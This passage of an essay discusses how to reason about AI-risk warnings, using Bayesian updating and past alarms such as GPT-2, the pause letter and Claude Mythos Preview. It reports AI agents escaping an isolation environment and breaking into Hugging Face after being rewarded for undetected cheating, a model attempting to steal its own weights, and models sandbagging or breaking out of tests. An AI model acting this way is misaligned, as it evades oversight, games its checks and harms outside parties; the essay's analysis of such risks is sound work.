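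The word "dangerous" can blur the difference between a risk and a likely outcome. A mountain road can be dangerous even though nearly every driver arrives safely. In the same sense, a person can sincerely believe that a model with a 3 per cent chance of enabling a disaster is dangerous. But at 3 per cent, the claim that the model can teach an amateur to make a pathogen is probably false. A speaker who uses "dangerous" for both claims may sound far more confident than they are.

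Test results often justify precaution without justifying the belief that a model is dangerous. Righetti thinks a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability probably doesn't pose that risk, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a non-expert build a weapon. But a failed test may be less reassuring than Righetti suggests. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests are generally not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful ability, and a tester may not have found the prompt that brings it out. So a company may have good reason to keep some safeguards on a model that failed the test, even while believing that the model is harmless.

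### Saying 30 per cent and meaning 3

Suppose someone believes a new model has a 3 per cent chance of causing serious harm but tells everyone the chance is 30 per cent, because the harm would be terrible. The listeners are considering different precautions, each worth taking above a different probability of harm.

| Precaution | Action threshold | Right choice at 3% | Choice after hearing 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
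| Outside audit | 1% | Act | Act |
| Three-month delay | 10% | Hold back | Act |
| Permanent ban | 50% | Hold back | Hold back |

The audit was already worth doing without the exaggeration, and the exaggeration does not persuade anyone to support the ban. It changes only the decision about the delay, and by the warner's own estimate it makes that decision worse. If the delay costs $1 million and a miss costs $9 million, then at a true probability of 3 per cent, delaying wastes an average of $970,000, while not delaying loses an average of $270,000.

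The error comes from counting the stakes twice. The listener's threshold of 10 per cent already assumes that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A warner who multiplies every probability by ten because misses are so bad makes this listener act whenever the true probability is above 1 per cent, which would be correct only if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

An organisation can add caution several times on the way to a decision. The graders might count doubtful answers as dangerous and raise a figure from 10 to 25 per cent. An analyst who does not know this might double the figure for safety, and a director might then apply a low threshold because lives are at stake. Each step may look prudent to the person taking it, but nobody has chosen the overall level of caution.

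*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds, since a cleverer prompt may reveal abilities the tests missed, and keeping a safety margin in the decisions based on them. This suggests that caution is better placed in the decisions, where other people can see it and argue with it.

Exaggerating a risk can lead to better decisions, because many people round small probabilities down to zero. Suppose a minister thinks the harm is serious enough to justify an audit at a 1 per cent chance, but she ignores any risk below 20 per cent. She wrongly does nothing when told the true figure of 3 per cent, but would rightly order the audit if told 30. The warner could instead tell her that the chance is 3 per cent and that an audit is worth its cost at anything above 1 per cent. This corrects her mistake without misleading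 a colleague who hears the same warning and weighs the stakes properly.

Exaggeration also deprives a warner of evidence against a charge of bias. If a warner accurately puts each of a hundred dangers at 3 per cent but announces them at 30, about three will occur. Someone who sincerely overestimates every risk tenfold would have the same record, so others cannot tell from it that the warner's private estimates were accurate.

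### Plain warnings or hedged ones

People who worry about AI disagree about how to speak to the public. Some want anyone who predicts when very powerful AI will arrive to stress the uncertainty, and anyone who proposes a strict rule to say that it guards against a possible disaster, not a certain one. They fear that critics will otherwise treat each rule that proves unnecessary as a failed prediction. Others reply that urgent political action is very hard to get if every message is hedged. They think exaggerated confidence damages a speaker's reputation mainly among technical experts, while politicians and the public matter more now. They accept short public messages that sound confident as long as the details are available elsewhere.

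Warnings that admit uncertainty sometimes lead to urgent action. Officials evacuate coasts before hurricanes that forecasters say may still turn away. But hurricane warnings have advantages that AI warnings lack, including long records and officials who already know what they will do at each level of risk. Caveats also get lost easily, as Kokotajlo's did in Patel's introduction.

The idea that only experts will notice exaggeration is harder to accept. The Bloomberg editors who told readers not to panic relied on surveys of expert opinion, so losing credibility with experts can soon affect what everyone else reads.

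Much of the dispute goes away if speakers hedge the probability and state the recommendation plainly. The manager could tell her board: "An attack is unlikely, but we must disconnect the pumps today." Her credence is four times her threshold for acting, so she has no reason to sound hesitant about the action. Honesty also doesn't require everyone to sound moderate. Some people really do put the chance of catastrophe at around 90 per cent. They may be wrong, but they aren't shading when they give that figure, and they would mislead listeners if they softened it.

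A speaker can also mislead without giving a number. Critics of one social media post objected that it said an AI model had tried to steal its own weights, the stored numbers that make it work, but left out that researchers had set up the situation as an experiment. Defenders called the post an ordinary summary, but it omitted the fact readers most needed to judge how often such behaviour might happen outside a laboratory.

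The two ways of speaking also affect trust differently if the harm does not come. Suppose a speaker says that the risk is 30 per cent a year, and ten years pass without harm. If that figure had been right and constant, the chance of ten quiet years would have been under 3 per cent, so listeners have good reason to think it was far too high. If the speaker had said 3 per cent a year, the chance would have been 74 per cent, and the quiet years would give listeners little reason to doubt the speaker.

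Hedging can also be abused. Some who favour it advise making fewer specific forecasts, partly to give critics less to attack. But a warning that something terrible might happen at some point can never be proved wrong, so listeners cannot use it to tell a careful speaker from a careless one. A speaker who says "3 per cent by the end of next year" admits just as much uncertainty, and after enough such forecasts others can check how good the speaker's judgement is.

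## How far should an ambiguous advance move a belief?

Someone who makes that forecast in January will probably see several new models before December, and will have to decide after each one whether 3 per cent is still right. Some observers raise their estimate whenever a model impresses them, and others never raise it. Probability theory limits how far any one result should move an estimate, though it cannot supply the right estimate.

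### From 5 per cent to 9.5

The shepherd's calculation, multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, is called Bayes' rule. Suppose an analyst gives 5 per cent credence to the claim that a company's new model could teach an amateur to make a pathogen. The model then scores well on a test about laboratory work, and she judges that score twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds rise from 1 to 19 to 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5 per cent. Her credence has nearly doubled, but the danger is still improbable. The score changes what she should do only about precautions whose action thresholds lie between 5 and 9.5 per cent.

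A colleague who hears "twice as probable if the danger is real" may conclude that the odds are now 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. He has ignored her starting odds of 19 to 1 against the danger, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who give their earlier beliefs too little weight, and finds that their beliefs follow the latest signals. They may even become less sure of something after evidence in its favour. For example, someone who is 90 per cent sure has odds of 9 to 1. If she gives that belief too little weight and treats the odds as 3 to 1, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 will bring her to 6 to 1, or 86 per cent.

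Observers can also easily consider only half of the ratio. They may be right that a dangerous model would have passed the test, but if a harmless model would have passed just as often, the ratio is 1 and the pass is no evidence either way.

The analyst's credence nearly doubled because she had not counted on a high score. Suppose instead that she has followed the trend for years and is about 90 per cent sure that the model will pass. She thinks a pass only slightly more probable if the danger is real (95 per cent) than if it is not (90 per cent). A pass then raises her credence from 5 per cent to 5.3. Whatever the likelihoods, her credence after a pass cannot exceed her earlier credence divided by the probability she gave to a pass, because danger and a pass together cannot be more probable than danger alone. Here that limit is 5.6 per cent. To reach 9.5 per cent, she must have given a pass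 a chance of 52.5 per cent at most. Someone who calls an advance "exactly on trend" and doubles their credence because of it has therefore made a mistake, either in this update or in their earlier probabilities.

The ceiling applies only to what the person expected. An analyst who was sure that a model would pass a test may still be surprised by how it passed, such as by breaking out of its test environment to look up the answers. That detail can shift her belief much more than the score does.

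### Results that worry people either way

If a pass would raise the analyst's credence, a fail must lower it. The table shows her credence after a pass and after a fail, starting from 5 per cent, for the test she expected the model to pass and for one she was unsure about.

| | Chance of a pass if the danger is real | Chance of a pass if not | Credence after a pass | Credence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
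| Pass expected | 95% | 90% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Pass uncertain | 60% | 30% | 9.5% | 2.9% |

In each row, the two later credences average 5 per cent when she weights them by how probable she thinks each result is. In the second row she expects a pass with probability 31.5 per cent and a fail with probability 68.5 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn that AI might wipe out humanity, named this rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence* in an essay of 2007. In symbols, where H is the hypothesis and E the evidence:

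P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Yudkowsky illustrates a breach of the rule with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. Accusers took a wicked life as proof that a woman was a witch, and a virtuous life as proof too, because witches pretend to be good. They also treated both fear and calm in prison as proof of guilt. An observer of AI makes the same mistake by treating a high score as a sign of danger and a low score as a sign that the model is hiding its abilities. A model might underperform on purpose, so a low score may be only slightly reassuring, but it cannot be alarming if a high score is too. If the observer thinks that both results would justify more worry, their credence was too low before the test.

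Shifts toward alarm and toward reassurance need not be the same size, though. Someone can coherently expect a long run of slightly reassuring days while allowing a small chance of one terrible day that would change their mind completely.

Some concerned people have come close to breaking the rule. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls overhearing one in 2018 who would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. Yudkowsky has described realising, after learning more about a subject, that almost any fact would have moved him the same way. A reader asked in *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* whether this violated his own rule. It would have if he had known beforehand which way the facts would move him and kept his old opinion. But he describes noticing this in retrospect, which amounts to discovering that the old opinion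 was wrong.

When people see only one result and one interpretation of it, they can't tell whether the opposite result would have led to the same conclusion. Writing down in advance how each result would be interpreted solves this. A blogger worried about AI tried this in October 2023, in *Some of my predictable updates on AI*. The blogger would have a substantial reason to revise their view if 2024 brought more than ten significant advances in making AI systems behave as intended, and a moderate reason if it brought fewer than three. It would be slightly reassuring if AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were no better by the end of 2024. The blogger still had to decide later what counted as "significant", and admitted that such a list might make it harder to change one's mind properly when something unforeseen happened.

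### Worrying in advance

Carlsmith applied the same rule to himself in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had noticed that after the release of a model such as GPT-4, many people who had been calm about AI became much more worried. That made sense for people the model surprised, but Carlsmith had expected models to improve quickly and still felt a jolt when he used them.

He explains the mistake with a future model he calls GPT-6, then hypothetical. Someone is 80 per cent sure that it will be "scary smart". If it turns out to be, they will put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent, and if not, at 10. Their estimate today should therefore be 42 per cent (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10). But the model is far away and hard to picture, so today they guess 20 per cent if it is scary smart and 10 if not, which gives 18 per cent overall. When the model arrives and is about as clever as they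 expected, their estimate jumps to 50 per cent.

Such a person will accept bets that they later regret. Before the release, they think a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe would be worth $20 if the model turned out to be scary smart, so they agree to sell it for $30 in that case. If the model does turn out to be scary smart, they value the ticket at $50 but have to sell it for $30.

Carlsmith found this error in his own work. In 2021 he estimated a 65 per cent chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by 2070, and a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by then. These estimates implied that if he were faced with such AI, he would think catastrophe less than 8 per cent likely. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his 5 per cent estimate. He concludes that people who expect more capable AI to arrive, and expect to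 be worried when it does, should be worried now.

The ceiling on a single update also limits how people should expect their views to change. Nobody should think there is more than a 1 in 2 chance that their credence will ever double, or more than a 1 in 10 chance that it will ever rise tenfold. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at 1 in 5 million and so should see at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that good evidence will ever bring him to 0.2 per cent. The same limit applies to pessimists. Someone 99.99 per cent sure of doom should see at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever falling to 99 per cent.

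But a sceptic can expect great advances in AI without being alarmed if he doubts that more capable systems would seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the fear of AI disempowering humanity depends on a strong version of the claim that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to seek power, and that none of the leading defences of this claim establishes the strong version. A more capable model gives little reason to change this view, while evidence that capable models do seek power would be a better reason.

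A rise in worry can be foreseeable and still rational. Carlsmith borrows an example from Grace in which a boat is heading down a river. The passengers are 80 per cent sure there is a waterfall ahead, and if there is, it has a 10 per cent chance of being big enough to kill them, so their credence in dying is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. They should therefore be 80 per cent confident that they will see no sign and become more worried. But their credence in dying should rise only to 10 per cent, and a passenger who jumps to 50 was not taking the waterfall seriously before. Similarly, someone who thinks very powerful AI is likely to arrive and will probably be harmless should worry a little more each year that progress does not stall.

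The weak point in Carlsmith's argument is that the rule exposes a mismatch between two estimates without showing which one to change. He gives the example of a person with a phobia of flying, who knows that once on board they will think a crash much more likely. They should plan to ignore that fear on the plane rather than adopt it at home. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self more, because that self will know more. This is persuasive when seeing the model supplies information, such as what it can do unaided, but less so when the model only does what he had predicted, because the added fear may then come from vividness alone. He thinks vividness can teach something too, as a soldier at the front grasps what a casualty is better than a journalist with accurate figures. But the soldier's horror is better evidence of how bad a death is than of how many people will die.

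People also lack the complete set of beliefs that the theory assumes. Carlsmith imagines someone who demands a probability that the next US president will be a potato, is told one in 10^50 and then one in 10^40, and gloats that the other person has updated by a factor of ten billion on no evidence. Tiny stated probabilities often express little more than disbelief, and it would be silly to hold anyone to them. He therefore advises people whose old estimate now looks foolish to admit the mistake and change the estimate as much as necessary. The rule is more useful for questioning a credence before the evidence comes than for limiting how far it moves afterwards.

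### What quiet trials prove

Most warnings are followed by little or no harm. Critics of SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill on safety testing for the largest AI models, argued that worried people had feared each earlier size of model and that each had proved safe. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten with an example from the war in Ukraine. One theory holds that each new type of weapon the United States sends carries a 2 per cent chance that Vladimir Putin will launch a tactical nuclear weapon, and a rival theory holds that the chance is zero. Someone who gives the theories even odds, and then sees three new types of weapon arrive without a nuclear launch, should still give the first theory a 48.5 per cent probability, because that theory gave a 94 per cent chance (0.98³) of no launch after all three.

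Someone who warns confidently deserves much less patience when the warnings fail. In Alexander's example, a pundit predicts a dictatorship before every election and puts the chance at 90 per cent for each term of office. A reader who thinks there is almost no chance, but trusts both views equally, would start at 45 per cent. After three terms without a dictatorship, the reader's estimate should be 0.09 per cent.

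The table extends the Ukrainian calculation. It shows how much credence a person should give the warner's theory if they started at 50 per cent and the only alternative was zero risk.

| Risk per trial, according to the warner | After 3 quiet trials | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45% | 27% |
| 10% | 42% | 26% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 26% | 3% | almost 0 |

So quiet trials do add up, even against a warner who gives each trial only a 2 per cent chance of going wrong, though it takes nearly 230 of them to bring even odds down to 1 in 100. When a warning has a deadline, quiet days lower belief slowly at first and much faster near the end. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that a disaster will come within 1,000 days and thinks each day equally likely. The first quiet day should barely affect them, but after 990 they should think it about as likely as not that the disaster will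 never come.

This arithmetic applies only to trials in which the harm could have happened. If a model was too weak to help anyone build a weapon, its harmless release is no evidence about a stronger successor, just as the patient's first three doses were poor evidence about the fourth. Past survival is also hard to interpret as evidence about extinction risk, because people can only examine records in which extinction hasn't happened. Philosophers disagree about how much reassurance such records provide.

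Alexander argues that AI must become dangerous sooner or later, because he finds it hard to believe that in the year 2500 it will still be unable to hack important systems or help terrorists. This seems reasonable, but it does not follow that AI will ever escape human control or kill everyone. A person can be nearly certain that AI will someday be able to help terrorists and still think there is a large chance that it will never escape control. For that person, each more powerful model that stays under control is slightly reassuring, and a critic can fairly ask people who warn of catastrophe how many such models it would take to reassure them.

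A failed warning can also reduce trust in the warner without making the danger less likely. If a pundit wrongly predicted every January that Fidel Castro would die that year, listeners should have ignored the pundit and relied on life tables, which still gave an old man a substantial chance of dying each year.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

People might do all this correctly and still misjudge how strong the evidence is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested how well people judge the strength of evidence when there is a right answer. In March 2021 they recruited participants online and kept the 500 who passed an attention check. A computer picked a green or a purple deck of cards with equal probability. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck held, saw one card from the chosen deck,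 and stated the chance that the deck was green. They could win a bonus for accuracy.

The decks came in 16 versions, from nearly identical to very different. In the hardest version, a card should have moved a participant from 50 per cent to about 50.5, and in the easiest to about 95. Participants treated the weakest signals as roughly twice as strong as they were, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and strong signals as weaker than they were. They went from overreacting to underreacting at cards that should have moved them to 64 per cent. On the curve the researchers fitted to the answers, someone who should reach 55 per cent reaches about 56.5, and someone who should reach 90 reaches only about 83.

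Participants who did better on a short test of careful reasoning made smaller errors in both directions, and practice helped. In another round, participants could buy up to three cards before guessing, and bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. When they saw three cards at once, they gave too little weight to the number of cards.

Laboratory stakes are small, so Augenblick and colleagues also studied more than 5 million betting transactions on over 20,000 sporting events, and more than 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Nobody knows how informative each day's news was, but a day's news usually reveals less about where the index will stand in three months than about where it will stand tomorrow. As the card experiment would suggest, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little near the end. In the options market,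 the excess movement disappeared about two weeks before expiry. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so they are less direct evidence about beliefs than the card experiment.

If observers of AI behave like this, they will overreact to each demonstration or awkward anecdote and underreact to a rigorous result or an accumulation of independent ones. The experiment gives no reason to expect undue alarm more than undue reassurance, since a weak reassuring signal invites the same overreaction. The cards also showed participants, in effect, how strong the evidence was, whereas people who disagree about AI often disagree about the strength of the evidence. Participants started at 50 per cent, far above the credence that most people give to catastrophe.

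### Changing one's mind too much

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) offers a way to detect overreaction without knowing the right answer. It defines the uncertainty in a belief p as p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50 per cent and zero at 0 or 100, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in the belief. For a person who updates correctly, total movement must on average equal the reduction in uncertainty, because evidence that keeps changing someone's mind should leave them surer in the end.

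For example, before two tosses of a fair coin, the chance of two heads is 25 per cent, and the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16.

| Tosses | Belief in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four cases are equally likely and their movements average 3/16, exactly the uncertainty that the tosses removed.

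Suppose a commentator's credence that AI will cause a major disaster by 2030 goes from 10 per cent to 30, back to 10, up to 30 and back to 10 as five models come out. Each step adds 0.2², or 0.04, so the movement is 0.16, while the uncertainty has not fallen. This looks bad, but one such series does not prove much, because the ceiling on updates allows a careful person to go through it with a probability of up to about 7 per cent. For someone who starts at 50 per cent, the paper's improved cut-off rules out correct updating with 95 per cent confidence once movement exceeds 2.69. A commentator going back and forth between 50 and 70 per cent would need 68 moves to pass it, although simulations suggest that the true limit is about half as high.

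Many series of estimates are more informative than one. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 forecasters' estimates for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that these moved 20 per cent more than the forecasters' growing certainty justified. People whose estimates moved too much on one question tended to do the same on others. Careful thinkers about AI may also change their estimates too much. Carlsmith admits that his worry rises and falls from day to day, and Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at a time, so their estimate depends on which part.

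The test is better at detecting people who change their beliefs too much than people who change them too little. A single series of estimates that hardly moves can never fail it, because the person may have received no useful evidence. A commentator who has said "1 per cent" about the same question every year, whatever happened, therefore passes. Augenblick and Rabin also note that other tests are better at detecting a steady drift towards one conclusion, which is what Carlsmith feared in himself.

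### Distortions on both sides

Concerned observers are not a random sample of those who have heard the arguments. If 1,000 people read a case for AI catastrophe and 50 find it convincing, those 50 are the most likely to take jobs in AI safety and write the next reports. Their agreement with one another is then weak evidence, because they would agree just as much if the case were bad. People who build AI are selected in the opposite direction. Many of those who think the work too dangerous never apply or, like Coxon, resign, and those who stay have salaries and shares that depend on the work continuing. This selection is imperfect, since Hubinger stays at Anthropic despite his estimate. Academic sceptics are also selected, because someone who decides early that AI is hype has little reason to study it closely.

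Counting one source several times is a subtler error. If the analyst treats five articles about one test as five separate results, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, her belief will rise from 5 per cent to 63 per cent, when it should have risen only to 9.5 per cent. Sceptics can make the same error with one embarrassing prediction repeated by ten columnists, or one survey of experts cited in several editorials.

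A source that would have reached the same conclusion whatever the facts were is not evidence for it. When a reader challenged the blogger who had listed expected updates, the blogger reviewed the reasons for thinking that chatbots make biological attacks more likely. One was a statement from Anthropic so vague that the blogger found it hard to imagine the company publishing the opposite conclusion. The blogger kept a weaker version of the claim and became much less certain of it.

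A vivid example can move people's beliefs too far, even when they expected it. Carlsmith read a paper in which researchers placed 25 AI characters in a simulated village, and the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. He immediately felt that he was more likely to be living in a simulation himself. But a friend had predicted such experiments months earlier, and Carlsmith had not doubted the prediction, so the paper should have had almost no effect on his belief.

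Familiar surroundings can be just as misleading. Carlsmith suggests that some people had imagined dangerous AI as part of a strange future world. When a machine does what they once feared and their daily lives still look ordinary, they conclude that it was nothing to fear after all.

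## What does the record of past alarms and forecasts show?

People often remember past alarms as larger than they were. The usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019 and held back because it was worried about spam, fake news and impersonation. The company's announcement did not mention a catastrophe, but critics of the AI safety movement recall GPT-2 as a harmless program that its makers thought too dangerous to release.

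### Warnings from 2019 to 2023

GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs about most familiar subjects, although a good sample took a few tries and the model sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI (2019) listed the misuses it feared in *Better language models and their implications*, and released only a much smaller version of the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

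Over the next nine months OpenAI published larger versions one at a time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on this "staged release", explains that the intervals gave people time to study the risks and benefits of each size. Meanwhile, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, several researchers reproduced all or part of OpenAI's work, and one of them, Conor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of the company.

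When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of its texts, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72 for the next size down, so publishing it seemed to add little risk. A centre at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write white supremacist or jihadist propaganda, so the ability OpenAI feared was real, although hardly anyone seemed to be using it.

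We don't know whether the delay prevented any misuse. The copies suggest that a determined group could have had the model anyway, as OpenAI acknowledged. OpenAI also thought that misuse would become more likely as text generators improved, and a year with little apparent misuse of a weak generator could not test that.

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a pause that was public and verifiable. More than 30,000 people signed, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

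No lab paused in response to the letter. Six months later, Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, found that companies and consumers had only adopted AI faster. After a year, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote for the institute that companies had, if anything, sped up, but he pointed to a burst of government activity: an executive order in the United States, the first global summit on AI safety, and the European Union's AI Act. He did not show that the letter caused any of these, and governments had other reasons to act, including the popularity of ChatGPT.

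More powerful systems have since arrived, and the worst outcomes have not happened. But the letter contains no probability or date for a catastrophe, so readers cannot tell how many signatories expected one and how many thought that reducing a small risk was enough to justify a six-month pause.

Some regulatory proposals of the time have held up less well. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposed a risk category for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models would have had to accept outside audits, maintain tight security, and promise to withdraw any model they could not prove trustworthy. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training of Llama 2, which Meta had already published, exceeded the lower limit. The EU later set its threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations,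 a hundred times that limit.

A threshold is not a prediction that models above it will do harm. If the proposal was a mistake, its drafters may have misjudged how burdensome the precaution would be, since proving a model trustworthy is much harder than submitting to an audit.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Three signatories of the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped to found Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic also withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview. It announced that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first, and promised $100 million in credits for using the model.

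Anthropic's warning was much graver than OpenAI's had been. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the company as expecting such abilities to spread soon, with consequences for economies, public safety and national security that "could be severe". One of the flaws the model found had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

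Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the claims made for language models, replied the next day in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He objected that the testers had switched off protections that a real attacker would meet, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work in simplified conditions, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. He felt that the public had been "played", though he also took the demonstration as proof that regulation and defences needed work. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also criticises the alarm, arguing that people with better tools for finding flaws should become better at constraining new models.

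In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that Mythos was an incremental advance. He noted that language models had been finding vulnerabilities for years, and that Mythos scored 83.1 per cent on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. He called that solid progress, a long way from a nightmare. However, the same scores mean that the share of failed tasks roughly halved, from 33.4 to 16.9 per cent, which may matter more to a defender who worries about the hardest attacks.

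An outside test soon gave better evidence than either the announcement or the replies. The UK government's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Before April 2025, no model could complete the institute's expert-level exercises, which involve breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time. The institute also tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6.

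The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but that it was unknown whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. This supports Marcus's complaint about the test conditions, but it fits less well with his view that the model was a small step, at least in this field.

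Five weeks later, Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version had finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second one, which the April version had failed, in three of ten. The institute's own forecasts had underestimated the pace of progress. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months and shortened this to 4.7 months in February, but Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then outpaced even that. It was unclear whether the trend had changed or had jumped only once.

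In May a different measurement caused alarm. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. It put Mythos's at 16 hours at least, and many commentators panicked. Marcus answered in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks were all software work, that a system which fails half the time is unreliable, and that the curve for 80 per cent success looked much less ominous. He also mocked the assumption that time horizons would keep doubling, comparing it to expecting a baby who doubles its weight in four months to weigh a trillion pounds by college.

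The measurement is also imprecise, as METR (2026) cautioned in January. Its estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Observers who drew strong conclusions from the exact height of the latest point were over-reading it. But the true value could also be higher than the estimate, so the uncertainty alone does not justify calm. Marcus did better than tell people to relax, because he made a testable prediction. He guessed that Mythos would complete under 20 per cent, perhaps under 10, of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid online work.

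The record of what followed the April warning is partial and comes mostly from Anthropic, which issued the warning. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped it find in an earlier version. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where Mythos reported 6,202 flaws it rated serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious, so they rejected nearly four in ten of the serious ratings they checked.

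Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A commenter on security expert Schneier's blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) argued that developers had known of nearly all the flaws and ignored them as unimportant, and another suspected a problem with the data. Anthropic said that the usual 90 days for repairs had not run out, some fixes go unannounced, and volunteers were overwhelmed. The review by outside firms makes it hard to believe that most of the flaws were trivial, although Anthropic chose which results to publish.

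In the same update, the company wrote that nobody, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such models. Eighteen days later it released one, Claude Fable 5, with restrictions meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company's position had changed. The release was consistent with Anthropic's statement in May that it hoped to release such a model soon. But outsiders had to take the company's word that the safeguards had become good enough in under three weeks, and a sceptic could reasonably suspect that the May statement had been too pessimistic.

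### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The journalist Singal recounts in *Will AI Kill You?* that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face and later paused some of its training. Singal reads the incident as a low-stakes example of what worried people had long predicted, that an AI system would do damage without malice while pursuing an assigned goal.

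An essay in Breakthrough Journal, by two longtime critics of apocalyptic environmentalism, gives a plainer account. Training had rewarded the agents for undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and huge amounts of computing power in a poorly secured environment, with its commercial safeguards turned off. The essay finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and compares such episodes to test flights, which push a prototype until something fails. Bloomberg's editors made a similar point in The Korea Times, adding that AI-assisted hackers had used traditional methods, only faster or with more sophistication.

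The two accounts agree on almost all the facts. Worried observers had predicted that training could teach systems harmful means to a goal and that people would fail to contain them. Bad rewards and weak containment are how those predictions would come true, so an explanation based on these ordinary causes does not refute them. The comparison with test flights also fails in one respect, because a test flight is not supposed to harm people outside the test.

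But the incident is weak evidence for the larger fear, because such accidents would probably also happen in a world where better engineering solves the problem. Suppose an observer puts the chance of an eventual catastrophe at 5 per cent, and thinks an incident like this was 90 per cent likely by now if the catastrophe is coming and 60 per cent likely if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the observer's estimate to about 7 per cent. Someone who had confidently said that agents could not do such things should revise their view of agents much more, and perhaps also their trust in their own judgement.

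### A search for failed predictions

None of these cases involves a warning that gave a date for a catastrophe and proved wrong, which would be the strongest evidence for the charge of crying wolf. The charge is still common. At a public discussion in late 2024, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, said people were discounting the predictions of AI safety advocates because new systems kept coming out and the world had not ended.

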